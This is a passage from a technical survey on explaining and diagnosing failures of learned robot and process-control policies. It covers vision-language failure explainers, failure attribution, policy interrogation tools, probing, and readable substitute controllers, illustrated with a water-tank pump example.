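The notes on contact change to "loss" when the bracket falls, but also when the robot releases it correctly over the tray. The VLM therefore has to compare the note with the task before it can classify the change as a failure.

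The later steps depend heavily on the choice of frames, because a VLM can't explain a slip that happened between two of the frames it sees. When Hosseinzadeh and colleagues used evenly spaced frames throughout, the results on real video fell more than when they removed the maps.

### Failures made to order

A VLM trained on general images has met few robot failures, and collecting them by hand is slow. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, solved this by spoiling successful runs. They started from simulated demonstrations of 79 tasks, each divided by *keyframes*, the positions the arm has to reach in turn. A program then went through the keyframes and introduced one of seven errors:

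| Failure | What the program changes |
|---|---|
| No grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it has closed |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe along one axis |
| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper to a different angle at a keyframe |
| Missing rotation | Stops the gripper from turning |
| Wrong order | Swaps keyframes, so that the arm moves to a drawer before opening it |
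| Wrong object | Applies the movements meant for one object to another |

The simulator's own success check showed which changes made the task fail. Because the program had made those changes itself, it could fill in a written answer from a template, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". This produced about 49,000 pairs of images and questions without anyone watching a failure and guessing its cause.

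Duan and colleagues trained a VLM on these pairs together with general questions about pictures. For each part of a task, the model receives a grid of images with a row for each camera and a column for each moment. It answers yes or no to whether that part succeeded, then gives a reason. Across three sets of robot failures outside its training data, it scored 10.3 percent higher than GPT-4o, which was given worked examples in its prompt.

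*RoboFAC* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video and to longer tasks. Its data contain 9,440 failed runs, all but 480 of them simulated, and about 78,600 questions with answers. Each stage of a task has a correct position, orientation, gripper closure, object and time, and a run fails if it departs from any of these or skips a stage. If the gripper should reach 300 mm along the table and reaches 320, the run has a position error of 20 mm. A technician needs a similar statement of correct behaviour for a pump. In the simulator, the correct values come from a scripted expert, and a short piece of code replaces the script at one stage to cause the failure. The code did not always produce the intended failure, so people checked the runs by hand and kept about three quarters.

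In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues also spoil written plans, for example by removing a step or swapping two steps. For their recordings of real robots, which nobody can rerun with an error inserted, they either change the written instruction so that it no longer matches the movement or alter the recording so that the robot appears to make no progress.

*Guardian* writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It learned to do this from examples written by a larger VLM, which was given the true reason for each failure. Pacaud and colleagues report that training on these examples made *Guardian*'s verdicts more accurate. But because the examples argue for an answer already known, fluent reasoning from *Guardian* is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

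### How well the programs name the event

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available VLM, on their simulated failures. It averaged 79.1 out of 100 on their benchmark, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o and 27.5 for Qwen2.5-VL before training. On real recordings, which most resemble a technician's and were not in its training data, it led GPT-4o by only 3 points, scoring 68.9 to GPT-4o's 65.9.

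Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested several models on the same benchmark and reported separate results for three questions: whether the run failed, what type of error occurred, and at which stage it occurred. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Simulated: failed? | Type | Stage | Real: failed? | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 21 | 71 | 96 | 43 | 52 |
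| Qwen2.5-VL | 52 | 26 | 22 | 83 | 38 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with *KITE* | 88 | 44 | 55 | 84 | 43 | 74 |
| *RoboFAC*'s model | 91 | 63 | 94 | 80 | 56 | 71 |
| *KITE* with extra training | 93 | 69 | 92 | 89 | 58 | 77 |

Condensing the video helped greatly in simulation, where Qwen2.5-VL's detection score rose from 52 to 88, but the gains on real video were only 1, 5 and 2 points. Even the best model chose the wrong type of error in about four out of ten real failures. A technician would use the error type to decide what to look at, but it only describes the event.

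Scores for free-text explanations are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues had another language model grade each explanation. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues measured how closely the wording and meaning of each explanation matched a reference answer. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, counts the words that two sentences share in the same order. If the reference is "the gripper moved too far left" and the model writes "the gripper moved too far right", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83, even though a robot that acted on the explanation would move the wrong way.

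Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, avoid this problem by asking the model only whether a run succeeded or failed. They also create examples of failure with less work than the other groups, by pairing a video of a successful run with an instruction for a different task, such as "rotate the red block left" when the video shows the block turning right. On simulated examples of this kind, their model was right 90 percent of the time with one camera, compared with 58 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

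The model also caught 89 percent of failures on a copy of the *AHA* test, compared with 70 percent for the model from *AHA*. About 85 percent of those failures were errors of control, such as a slip or a wrong rotation, which *I-FailSense* had not trained it on. But the copy contained only failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100 percent, and the model may be biased towards that answer. When Grislain and colleagues applied the simulation-trained model to real recordings from two camera views, it recognised only 32 percent of the successful runs, if "positive" means a successful run there as it does elsewhere in the paper. The same figures imply that it flagged 92 percent of the failures. After training on real recordings, it reached 74 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for Qwen2.5-VL without special training.

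A plant that installed such a detector would need to know how often it flags good runs, because staff would soon ignore an alarm that sounded on two out of three good runs.

### Finding the earlier step

GPT-4o and the version of Qwen in these comparisons are old models. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a harder problem. Each model acted as a *coding agent*, writing a program to control a simulated robot and revising it after receiving a report on how it had performed. The program consisted of named skills, such as finding an object, grasping it and planning a path.

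To repair the program, the agent had to work out which skill had caused the failure. Chen and colleagues varied the report and measured success on arrangements of the scene that the agent had not worked with. The results, in percent, are for Opus 5:

| Report to the agent | Tool Hanging | Syringe Packing | Gear Meshing | USB-C Insertion | Cable Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
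| At the end of the run only | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| After each motion | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| After each skill | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench by its ring. When the agent received a report only at the end, it learned that the wrench had missed the hanger. It attributed the failure to the final reaching movement and rewrote that part repeatedly, but success stayed at 7 percent. The error had occurred earlier, when the program estimated the ring's position incorrectly. Reports after each skill included the estimate that the skill had returned, which exposed the error, and success rose to 90 percent. Reports on each motion were more frequent but left out steps in which nothing moved, such as estimating a position.

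More detail did not always help. In Syringe Packing, the agent did best with a report at the end of the run. A failed run in this task ends with the syringe lying outside the container or across its opening, so the final state shows what went wrong.

The way a report expresses positions also matters. When Chen and colleagues described a scene to the agent using coordinates measured from a fixed point in the room, it succeeded on Tool Hanging 25 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when they described the same scene using positions relative to the objects. Adding labels for the useful parts of each object raised the success rate to 90 percent. The agent could in principle have calculated the relative positions from the coordinates. A diagnostic assistant in a plant may likewise do better with "inflow is 2 litres per minute below demand" than with separate columns for inflow and demand.

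A buyer also cannot judge a model's skill at diagnosis from its first attempt. In a comparison of models with access to both expert skills and full reports, four began with average success rates between 43 and 45 percent. After two rounds of reports, Opus 5 at a high-effort setting reached 74 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64, GPT-6 Astra 48, and Claude Sonnet 5 46.

These results don't apply directly to a learned policy. The agent found the bad estimate because a named skill had returned it as a value, but a network that turns images straight into movements returns no such value. A plant can still record more of what happens between the policy's action and the final result. With a flow meter on the pump's outlet, the log in Case A would show 8 litres per minute at 5 volts as soon as the new pump started, well before the low alarm.

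### How people agree on a cause

Researchers can check whether a program has blamed the right step only if people agree on which step that is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, used an explicit rule to identify it. Their simulated robot moves around a kitchen and carries out tasks with 2 to 15 parts. Its policy succeeded in 80 percent of single-part tasks but in 19 of 100 runs of the longer ones.

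For each of the 81 failed runs, they looked for errors and checked whether the robot recovered within its next three attempts at replanning. They blamed the earliest unresolved error that prevented the robot from completing the task. If the robot never managed to pick up a cup, for example, they blamed the grasp rather than the later failure to place the cup. By this rule, 21 percent of failures came from planning, 26 percent from moving to a bad position and 53 percent from handling the object.

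All three reviewers agreed on 26 of 30 randomly chosen failures. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. This is high, but the reviewers had help that a technician would lack. Codex, a coding agent, had proposed labels for them to check, which may have steered them towards the same answers. The diagnosis also used the simulator's exact record of where every object was.

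Some of the agreement comes from the rule. A different rule, such as blaming the error that would be cheapest to prevent, could produce equally consistent labels but identify different causes. The rule also assumes that some step went wrong. In Case A, the policy outputs the voltage it learned and the pump responds as its data sheet specifies, so reviewers would first have to decide whether 5 volts counts as an error.

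### Testing whether an attribution is any use

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, tested their attributions more practically, by checking whether a robot improved when its training relied on them. Their system chooses a grasp, and a policy then moves the object. The system sorts failures into three groups: a grasp in the wrong place for the task, an unstable grasp, and a failure of the planning or policy that followed.

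The labels come from repeated trials. After setting aside grasps that are plainly in the wrong place, the researchers fix a grasp and run the policy 100 times with small random changes. If 85 runs succeed, the task is possible from that grasp, so they attribute the 15 failures to the policy. If only 10 succeed and the object often slips, they blame the grasp. They discard cases with success rates between 20 and 80 percent or give them less definite labels. A network then learns to predict these labels from a single run, using the instruction, observations, the grasp and a summary of events such as drops and collisions.

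Its output is a set of probabilities, which the system adds up into two weights:

w(grasp) = p(wrong place) + p(unstable)

w(policy) = p(planning or policy failure)

If the three probabilities for a failure are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the grasp gets a weight of 0.7 and the policy gets 0.3. The failure then has only a small effect on the policy's training, which keeps the policy from learning to make up for bad grasps.

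To test whether the attributions mattered, Xu and colleagues shuffled them, so that each kind of label was as common as before but was attached to the wrong failures. The table gives average success in percent on two simulated tasks, for a policy trained with PPO and one trained by imitation.

| Training | PPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.8 | 23.0 |
| Grasp and policy both updated, no attribution | 51.6 | 24.4 |
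| Shuffled attributions | 24.0 | 16.1 |
| Predicted attributions | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Attributions from the simulator's own records | 80.4 | 72.0 |

Extra training with the shuffled labels made both policies worse, so in this system wrong attributions were worse than none. The predicted attributions worked nearly as well as those based on the simulator's records.

Xu and colleagues also had two people label 150 simulated failures without seeing the system's answers. The two agreed on 143, and the system matched the human label in 138. On a real robot, it matched in 49 of 58 failures, counting as errors the seven that the reviewers could not clearly classify. Both reviewers were authors who had helped design the method, so this is not an independent check. Xu and colleagues say that the labels don't establish the full physical cause.

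The system cannot output "unknown". If a camera fails or a cable comes loose, it still has to divide the blame between the grasp and the policy. Someone could add a class for camera faults, but they would first have to think of that kind of fault.

### Why the policy acted as it did

Even a perfect result from this system would go no further than "planning or policy failure", where the backward trace also ended in Case A. The program identifies the policy as the part to work on but does not explain why the policy produced that movement.

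The other programs have the same limit, since they examine the run from outside. A VLM may still write something that sounds like the policy's reason. *RoboFAC*'s categories make this more likely because they attribute position errors to "limited spatial reasoning" or to a poor translation of instructions into positions. In the simulated training data, code moved the arm to the wrong place, and no policy had reasoned about space. A model trained on these examples can learn what a position error looks like, but it has no examples of why a neural network makes one.

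Finding the reason for a policy's failure can require more than a recording. In the earlier example, a VLM watching Fei and colleagues' robot reach for soup instead of tomato sauce could correctly report "wrong object". But Fei and colleagues found evidence that the policy was largely ignoring its instructions by running it again with a blank one. Ahmed and colleagues look for the reason in the policy's activations, which a video does not contain.

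Training the programs on deliberately created failures also limits how they can describe an event. Duan and colleagues chose their seven errors after reviewing large collections of real robot recordings and runs of trained policies. Pacaud and colleagues report that their failure types reflect what happened when they ran a real policy in the simulator. Both lists therefore probably cover the common failures of the robots they came from. But a distribution shift can produce failures that were rare or absent when the researchers drew up their lists, and a model trained on such a list will tend to describe a new failure as the most similar one on it.

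### When the correction works

Several of these studies use the explanation to guide the robot and count how often the task then succeeds. Lu and colleagues tried this on four tasks with a real robot arm. They paused the robot at a set time, had a model watch the video so far and write a correction, and added the correction to the robot's instruction. They repeated this up to four times in each run.

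The robot succeeded in 61 percent of runs (49 of 80) with *RoboFAC*'s advice on movements, 56 percent (45) with GPT-4o's advice, and 48 percent (38) with the same number of attempts and no advice. Each task had 20 runs. With *RoboFAC*'s advice on the order of steps, the robot succeeded in 50 percent of runs, the same as with advice from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which had scored far lower on the benchmark. In this trial, a better score for explaining failures did not reliably lead to more successful repairs. Lu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to the robot's policy, which had trouble following complicated instructions.

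In simulation, *Guardian* raised a robot system's success rate on ten unfamiliar tasks from 45 to 54 percent by checking each step and passing its explanations to the planner. Duan and colleagues report that success rates in three robot systems were on average 21.4 percent higher with feedback from *AHA* than from GPT-4 models.

These gains help the robot finish its work, but they are weak evidence that an explanation was true. On the tank, the nearest equivalent to a written correction is a new setpoint. In Case A, the level settles 25 cm below the setpoint of 200 cm, so an assistant might advise raising the setpoint to 225 cm. If the policy's formula still holds at that setpoint, the level returns to 200 cm. The same advice works in Case B, where the flow meter has drifted, and in Case C, where the pump is weak and demand is low. The correction would therefore have appeared to confirm whichever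 of the three explanations the assistant gave.

### A recording of the tank

None of these robot studies tested a process plant. The tank shows which parts of the method might transfer.

A program that condenses the log by looking for rapid change would do well in Case A. The level falls at half a centimetre per minute when the new pump starts and a tenth of a centimetre per minute when the alarm sounds, so the trend is steepest at the right moment. In Case B, if the meter drifts over a month, no part of the trend is steep. The program would fall back on evenly spaced samples and could report that the level had been sinking for weeks, without identifying a moment when anything happened.

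To train an explainer by *AHA*'s method, engineers would add a worn pump, a leak or a drifting meter to normal runs of the tank's simulator. A run with a pump worn to 1.6 litres per minute per volt produces the same log as Case A, so in Case A the explainer would describe the falling level correctly but attribute it to wear. Adding "pump too small for the policy" to the list of causes would not fix this, because the two causes produce identical readings. *OperAItor*'s test on a simulated chemical process would not reveal this weakness, since each of its 20 scenarios contained a true fault.

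A language model has an advantage over a program that reads only numbers because it can use the maintenance log and the pump's data sheet along with the trends. If the log records a new pump on the morning the level began to fall, and the data sheet gives 1.6, the model has enough information to rule out wear. To conclude that the policy is tuned for a pump of 2, it would also need the training range, which the plant may have to request from the vendor.

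## Putting questions to the policy

A recording of a failure doesn't show why the policy acted as it did, but engineers can experiment on the policy if they have a runnable copy. They can change one input and see how the output responds, or let the policy run forward in a simulator. Most of these experiments require programming skills that the technician on the night shift doesn't have. An *interrogation interface* lets the technician type a question in ordinary language, then runs a suitable analysis on the policy and puts the result into words.

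Hayes and Shah (2017) proposed an early system that answered questions about a robot's behaviour by filling in sentence templates. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models instead of templates in *TalkToAgent*. They built it for process control, so it is closer to the technician's problem than the robot studies are.

### From a question to an analysis

A technician might ask why the tank's policy gave the pump 6.25 volts at ten o'clock. *TalkToAgent* answers such questions with five language-model agents, which by default are all GPT-4.1 with different instructions. The *coordinator* chooses an analysis and fills in its settings, such as the time. If the analysis needs new code, the *coder* writes it and the *evaluator* checks whether it does what the user asked. If the code crashes or fails that check, the *debugger* writes advice and the coder tries again. The *explainer* then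 writes a short answer using the results, a description of the plant and a guide to reading the charts.

Fixed analysis programs calculate the numbers in the answer, so asking the same question twice can change the wording but not the calculation. Plant staff who want to keep an answer as evidence should therefore save the numbers along with the text.

### Which inputs mattered

For questions about inputs, *TalkToAgent* uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. The result here is the difference between the policy's present output and its output at a baseline, such as normal operation. The participants are the inputs. The calculation switches the inputs from their baseline values to their present values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter, so it takes the average over all orders:

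φ(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S stands for each group of inputs that leaves out j. f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their present values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Suppose the policy could output at most 7 volts, and that demand had risen from 10 to 14 litres per minute while the level was 25 cm low. Switching demand first raises the voltage from 5 to 7, and the error then adds nothing. Switching the error first adds 1.25 volts, which leaves only 0.75 for demand. On average, demand accounts for 1.375 volts of the 2-volt rise and the error for the other 0.625.

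An exact calculation has to try every group of inputs, which is feasible with six inputs but not with a camera image. *TalkToAgent* uses a faster method called DeepSHAP. For each layer of the network, DeepSHAP calculates the ratio of the change in outputs to the change in inputs, then multiplies these ratios across layers.

The tank's policy, u = d/2 + 0.05e, adds a demand term and an error term, so the order makes no difference. With normal operation as the baseline, the settled readings in Cases A (the smaller pump) and B (the drifting flow meter) give these values:

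| | Baseline voltage | From demand | From the level error | Present voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5 V | 0 | +1.25 V | 6.25 V |
| Case B | 5 V | −1.25 V | +1.25 V | 5 V |

Both rows describe the policy correctly. In Case A, the explainer could truthfully write that the policy raised the voltage because the level was low, but the technician already knows that the level is low. Pump strength is not one of the policy's inputs, so the Shapley values cannot identify it. The zero for demand could even mislead the technician, because the policy's outdated assumption is in the demand term, where the policy divides by 2. Demand gets a zero only because it is at its usual value.

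The result for Case B is more useful because the −1.25 volts from demand draws attention to the flow meter. But Case C, where the pump is weak but the meter is accurate, produces the same readings and therefore the same values.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline were a busy week in which demand averaged 12 litres per minute and the level stayed at 200 cm. Case A would then show −1 volt from demand and +1.25 volts from the error. If the baseline came from yesterday's log, when the tank had already settled at 175 cm, every value would be zero. An interface should state its baseline in the answer, because a technician has no other way to notice a bad one.

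### What outcome to expect

Some actions make sense only because of what they lead to. For questions about purpose, *TalkToAgent* breaks down the *Q-value*, the total reward that should follow from taking action a in state s and then letting the policy continue:

Q(s, a) = expected sum, over parts k and time steps t, of γ^t × r(t, k)

The reward at each step has several parts, and r(t, k) is part k at step t. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The coder rewrites the reward formula to return each part separately, and a simulated run supplies the future values. For the tank, the parts would be the penalties for squared error and electricity use. A chart could show a large error penalty now that shrinks over the next two hours, which would mean the policy was using electricity to refill the tank.

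The simulator produces the forecast, which does not show that the policy itself contains a prediction. The discount factor also limits how far ahead the answer is informative. Kim and colleagues trained their policy with γ = 0.9 and a step of 20 seconds, so an error ten minutes ahead has about 4 percent of the weight of an error now. With the same settings, the low alarm in Case A, about 80 minutes after the new pump starts, would have almost no effect on the Q-value.

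### What would have happened otherwise

A *counterfactual* states what would have happened had one thing been different. Kim and colleagues' tool accepts three forms of counterfactual and runs each changed version in a simulator so the user can compare it with the original.

A user can ask about a particular action, such as holding the pump at 6.25 volts for an hour. A user can also describe a style of control in words like "cautious" or "aggressive", which the coordinator translates into a smoothing factor α:

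new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

If the original policy jumps from 5 to 6 volts, α = 0.3 gives 5.3, then 5.51, then about 5.66. With α = 1.5, the voltage overshoots to 6.5 and swings back to 5.75. For "opposite" behaviour, the tool reflects the actions around their starting value, so 6 volts becomes 4. A negative α in the first formula would make the voltage move further from 6 volts at each step, from 4 to 2 to −2. Because the formula reshapes the original series of actions, it shows the effect of smoother voltages, but a more cautious controller might have chosen different voltages as the level changed.

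The third form replaces the policy with another controller, such as one that only switches a pump between two voltages. The coder writes this controller as a short program. Kim and colleagues restrict the program to simple rules and tell the coder to refuse requests for PID control. The most natural question of this kind is probably what the PI fallback would have done, but a technician who asked it would get an error message.

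### When the simulator is out of date

Every counterfactual relies on a simulator, and after a distribution shift the simulator may be wrong. In Case A, the tank has settled at 175 cm, and a technician asks what will happen if the policy stays in control. The training simulator still has k = 2, so it calculates that 6.25 volts brings in 12.5 litres per minute. It predicts that the level will start rising at once and come within 1 cm of the setpoint in a little over two hours, but the real level stays 25 cm below the setpoint.

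The simulator can also make the right remedy look wrong. Suppose the technician asks what would have happened if the pump voltage had been held at 6.25 volts from the moment the new pump started. The real tank would have stayed at 200 cm, but the simulator predicts a rise of 37.5 cm in the first hour. The explainer would presumably describe the 6.25-volt setting as much worse control than the policy's.

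In Case B, the simulator takes the meter's 7.5 litres per minute as the true demand and predicts that 5 volts will refill the tank along the same curve as in Case A. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

A technician can see that the forecast has failed by comparing the level after ten minutes with the simulator's prediction, which in both cases is a rise of about 5.5 cm. An interface could do this automatically by first simulating the last few hours and comparing the result with the log, much as RL Diagnosis compares observations with a simulator. If the two disagree, it should show the disagreement and withhold the counterfactual.

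### The test on four tanks

Kim and colleagues tested their tool on a simulated plant with four connected tanks, a common benchmark in control engineering. Two pumps send water to all four tanks, and the upper two drain into the lower two. The policy receives the four levels and the two errors, and sets both pump voltages to hold the lower tanks at their setpoints. Because each pump affects both lower tanks, correcting one level can disturb the other.

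The researchers wrote 90 questions, 20 each about inputs, outcomes, actions and styles of control, and 10 about replacement controllers. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 sent 97.5 percent of them to the right analysis, averaged over ten repeats. Without examples, it sent 96.6 percent correctly. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 88.7 percent with examples and 85.0 percent without. Most mistakes were on requests such as "keep the same action", which could reasonably go to more than one tool. GPT-4.1 filled in the settings correctly every time.

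Generating replacement controllers was harder. The coder had up to ten attempts at each of the ten requests, and the researchers repeated the test seven times. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and the number of requests that never succeeded. Without it, the coder often repeated the same programming error. The evaluator, also a language model, judged whether each program that ran did what the user wanted, so a mistake that both models missed would have counted as a success.

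Kim and colleagues examined examples of the written explanations and judged them accurate and intuitive, but one of these explanations left out a relevant result. The user had asked why the policy didn't take the opposite action for 200 seconds, to stop the level in one tank from first moving the wrong way. From the charts, the researchers concluded that the opposite action eased this problem in that tank but worsened it in the other. The answer printed in their supplement states that the opposite action amplified the effect and destabilised both levels, and doesn't mention the improvement the user had asked about.

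The supplement also gives slightly different Shapley values from the main paper, because the researchers had corrected an error in their code. The correction did not change the main conclusion. But an explainer can write an equally fluent answer from faulty numbers, and a technician could not tell from the answer that the numbers were wrong.

The study included no operators, and the questions were about a simulated plant that the same simulator could reproduce. The 97.5 percent figure therefore measures how well the tool interprets questions. It doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone find the cause of a failure after conditions change.

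### Probing the policy with chosen inputs

An engineer can also skip the interface and feed the policy a series of made-up observations. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a policy for industrial air compressors. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator fitted to a tool factory with three compressors, then checked it against about two weeks of recorded factory data. On one representative day, it used about 4 percent less energy than the installed controller, though it did not control the real machines.

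They probed the policy by fixing the air pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, then raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity and plotting the policy's output. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, and with three it rose in steps as the policy brought in more machines. Both patterns make physical sense, and an operator could recognise an odd pattern without knowing anything about neural networks.

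On the tank, this method reveals a pump mismatch that the Shapley values miss. If a technician gives a copy of the policy a level of 200 cm, a setpoint of 200 cm and a demand of 10 litres per minute, the copy returns 5 volts. At zero error, a policy trained to hold the level steady should return the voltage at which the simulated pump matched demand, so that pump must have delivered 10 litres per minute at 5 volts. The data sheet for the new pump in Case A gives 8 litres per minute at that voltage. The test needs only one probe and one data sheet, and it doesn't disturb the plant.

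In Case B, the result of the same probe matches the original pump's data sheet, so the flow meter is a more likely cause. In Case C, the result also matches the data sheet, but the pump has weakened since the sheet was written.

The method works best when the policy has few inputs, since nobody can sweep through every possible camera image. Bezold and colleagues' network has a memory layer, so its output can depend on earlier steps that a single invented observation leaves out. A smooth curve at a demand of 18 litres per minute would not mean that the policy was reliable there, because the curve doesn't mark where the training range ends.

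The researchers also calculated *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. They averaged the size of each gradient over 800 random observations. Gradients and Shapley values gave largely the same ranking of the inputs, with air pressure first and usually the nearest demand forecast second.

The two methods can give different results for the same moment because they measure different things. For the tank's policy, the gradient is 0.5 volts per litre per minute of demand and 0.05 volts per centimetre of level error. For variations typical of training, 2.5 litres per minute and 5 cm, demand has five times as much influence as level error. Yet in Case A, the Shapley value for demand is zero. Either result could be the correct answer when a technician asks which input matters most, so an interface has to make clear which measure it is showing.

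Bezold and colleagues compared the finished policy with a copy trained for only five rounds. In the copy, the most influential input was the load on one compressor, which makes little physical sense. They conclude that such analyses are informative only when a policy already works reasonably well. For fault-finding, however, an implausible ranking is useful because it is a sign that something may be wrong with the policy. Because their Shapley values apply to the summed output of all the compressors, they would miss the effect of an input that raised one compressor's output and lowered another's by the same amount.

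### Searching for conditions that cause failure

When nobody knows which condition has changed, engineers can run the policy under many conditions and find which ones produce the failure. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a visual tool for this, built with Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. The policy in the study tilted a circular maze on a robot arm to roll a ball into the centre. It had learned in simulation, where the friction might differ from that of the real maze. The tool groups the ball's paths from hundreds of simulated tests and shows them alongside settings such as friction, so an expert can see which settings are associated with failure. The expert can then compare the policy's internal activity in good and bad runs. The tool is designed for specialists who want to improve a policy, and it would be hard to use during an alarm.

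For the tank, a sweep over pump strengths gives a settled level of 189 cm at k = 1.8, 175 cm at 1.6 and 157 cm at 1.4. A technician with the readings from Case A could match them to k = 1.6. The readings from Case B would be ambiguous because, if both the pump strength and the true demand can vary, every combination in which true demand is five times k gives a level of 175 cm, a demand reading of 7.5 and a voltage of 5.

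A full sweep becomes slow when many conditions can change at once. RoboMD (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), the search method for robot policies mentioned earlier, trains a second policy to look for failures. The method starts from recorded successes and failures under known changes, such as a different table colour or dimmer light. A network turns the image and a short description from each run into 512 numbers, arranged so that runs with the same outcome lie close together. The search policy moves through this space, earning reward for reaching regions of failure and losing it for straying far from the recorded runs or repeatedly returning to the same place.

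The search takes few resources because the robot doesn't move. At each point, the method assumes the same outcome as in the nearest recorded run, so its findings are predictions of failure. Sagar and colleagues tested these predictions on 500 pairs of one success and one failure. The search policy ranked 80.7 percent of the pairs correctly on average, compared with 54.3 percent for GPT-4o with five worked examples. On changes the search policy had not trained on, its accuracy ranged from 61 to 80 percent across four simulated tasks.

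Sagar and colleagues also used the predictions to repair a robot policy. They retrained it on the failures that the search ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 67.9 to 92.8 percent. Retraining on all the known failures took about seven times as much data and raised accuracy to 85.5 percent.

All these tests involved robots handling objects, and most of the changes were visible to a camera. A version for the tank would have to vary the pump and the meter. It could then show, for instance, that with a pump of k = 1.7 the low alarm does not sound at a demand of 10 litres per minute but does at 15. Engineers choose which changes to include in the starting data, based on their experience of what tends to break a policy. If they never varied the pump, the search would have little chance of finding Case A.

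### Readable substitutes

Engineers can train a simple model to imitate the policy and then read that model, instead of querying the policy one case at a time. They often use a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no tests such as "is the demand above 11?" that ends in an action.

Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, made one for a simulated submarine cooling loop. After its pumps fail, the loop can still carry heat away because hot water rises and cool water sinks. Their policy switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor's power, to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. It receives the vessel's tilt and three recent temperatures from each side of the loop.

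The researchers trained a tree on records of the policy's actions, using only the two current temperatures. At a depth of 11 tests, the tree chose the same action as the policy in up to 97 percent of cases. Leaving out the other five inputs made the tree easier to read but, as they acknowledge, "unusable to control the system".

The tree showed that the policy, strangely, turned on all the heaters when one side of the loop was much hotter than the other. The water never reaches such a state in the simulator, so training had never penalised this behaviour. Montana and colleagues regard it as arguably harmless for that reason. But in a real plant the policy receives temperatures from sensors, and a faulty sensor could report a large difference that doesn't exist. Technicians would want to know about this reaction before changed conditions trigger it.

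A substitute can match the policy closely on the records used to fit it and still be wrong under other conditions. Suppose engineers fit a substitute to a month of tank records in which the level stayed within 1 cm of the setpoint. The formula u = d/2 would match the policy to within 0.05 volts on those records. But in Case A, it predicts 5 volts when the policy gives 6.25, because the records contained almost nothing about how the policy reacts to a low level. Bezold and colleagues also warn that readable substitutes may be less reliable under distribution shift.

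Trees can also grow too large to read. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing tool, Trustee, to a controller that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. This produced a tree with 195 decision points. Pruning cut that to 61, but explaining a single choice still meant following seven tests on several measurements from different moments. For a controller that sets the rate of data traffic, the full tree matched the controller's output only 21.5 percent of the time.

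*Agua* explains choices with broader concepts, such as "rapidly depleting buffer" or "volatile network conditions". A language model proposes the concepts from published surveys of the field, and an engineer edits the list. A small network then learns to estimate from the controller's activations how strongly each concept is present. The last step is a weighted sum:

output = W × concept scores + b

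Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and the explanation lists how much each concept added. This substitute matched the data-traffic controller 93.6 percent of the time and the video controller 98.3 percent.

In one example, an operator wanted to know why the video controller had chosen low quality even though its buffer was recovering. *Agua* gave extreme network degradation as the main reason. The log supported this, since the time to send each piece of video had risen from one second to three before falling back to two.

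The match rates show that the substitute reproduces the controller's outputs, but not that each concept score is right, because the training labels come from comparing a language model's description of the data with the wording of the concepts. The method also requires concepts that someone could infer from the controller's inputs. For the tank, "level well below setpoint" would qualify, but "pump too small" would not. In Case A, *Agua* would therefore have the same limit as the Shapley values.

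### Controllers that are readable from the start

Engineers could avoid the gap between a policy and its substitute by training a readable controller from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that do this and 34 that train a readable substitute for an opaque policy. The readable controllers include sets of rules, decision trees, equations and short programs. The largest group, with 20 works, divides a task into smaller ones with a separate policy for each, and 8 of those works were not mainly about making policies understandable.

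For the tank, engineers could set the controller's form as u = d/k + c × e and let training find k and c. The technician could then check and correct k, as with the formula entered by hand. The wrong pump would still cause the failure in Case A, but the diagnosis and repair would take a few minutes.

The usual objection is that a readable controller may perform worse, because a short formula may not capture the behaviour that makes a learned policy worth buying. At Yokkaichi, where conventional control had failed, requiring a readable controller might have left the operators setting the valves by hand. Enlarging the formula or tree to recover the lost performance can make it unreadable again, as with the 195 decision points in the video example.

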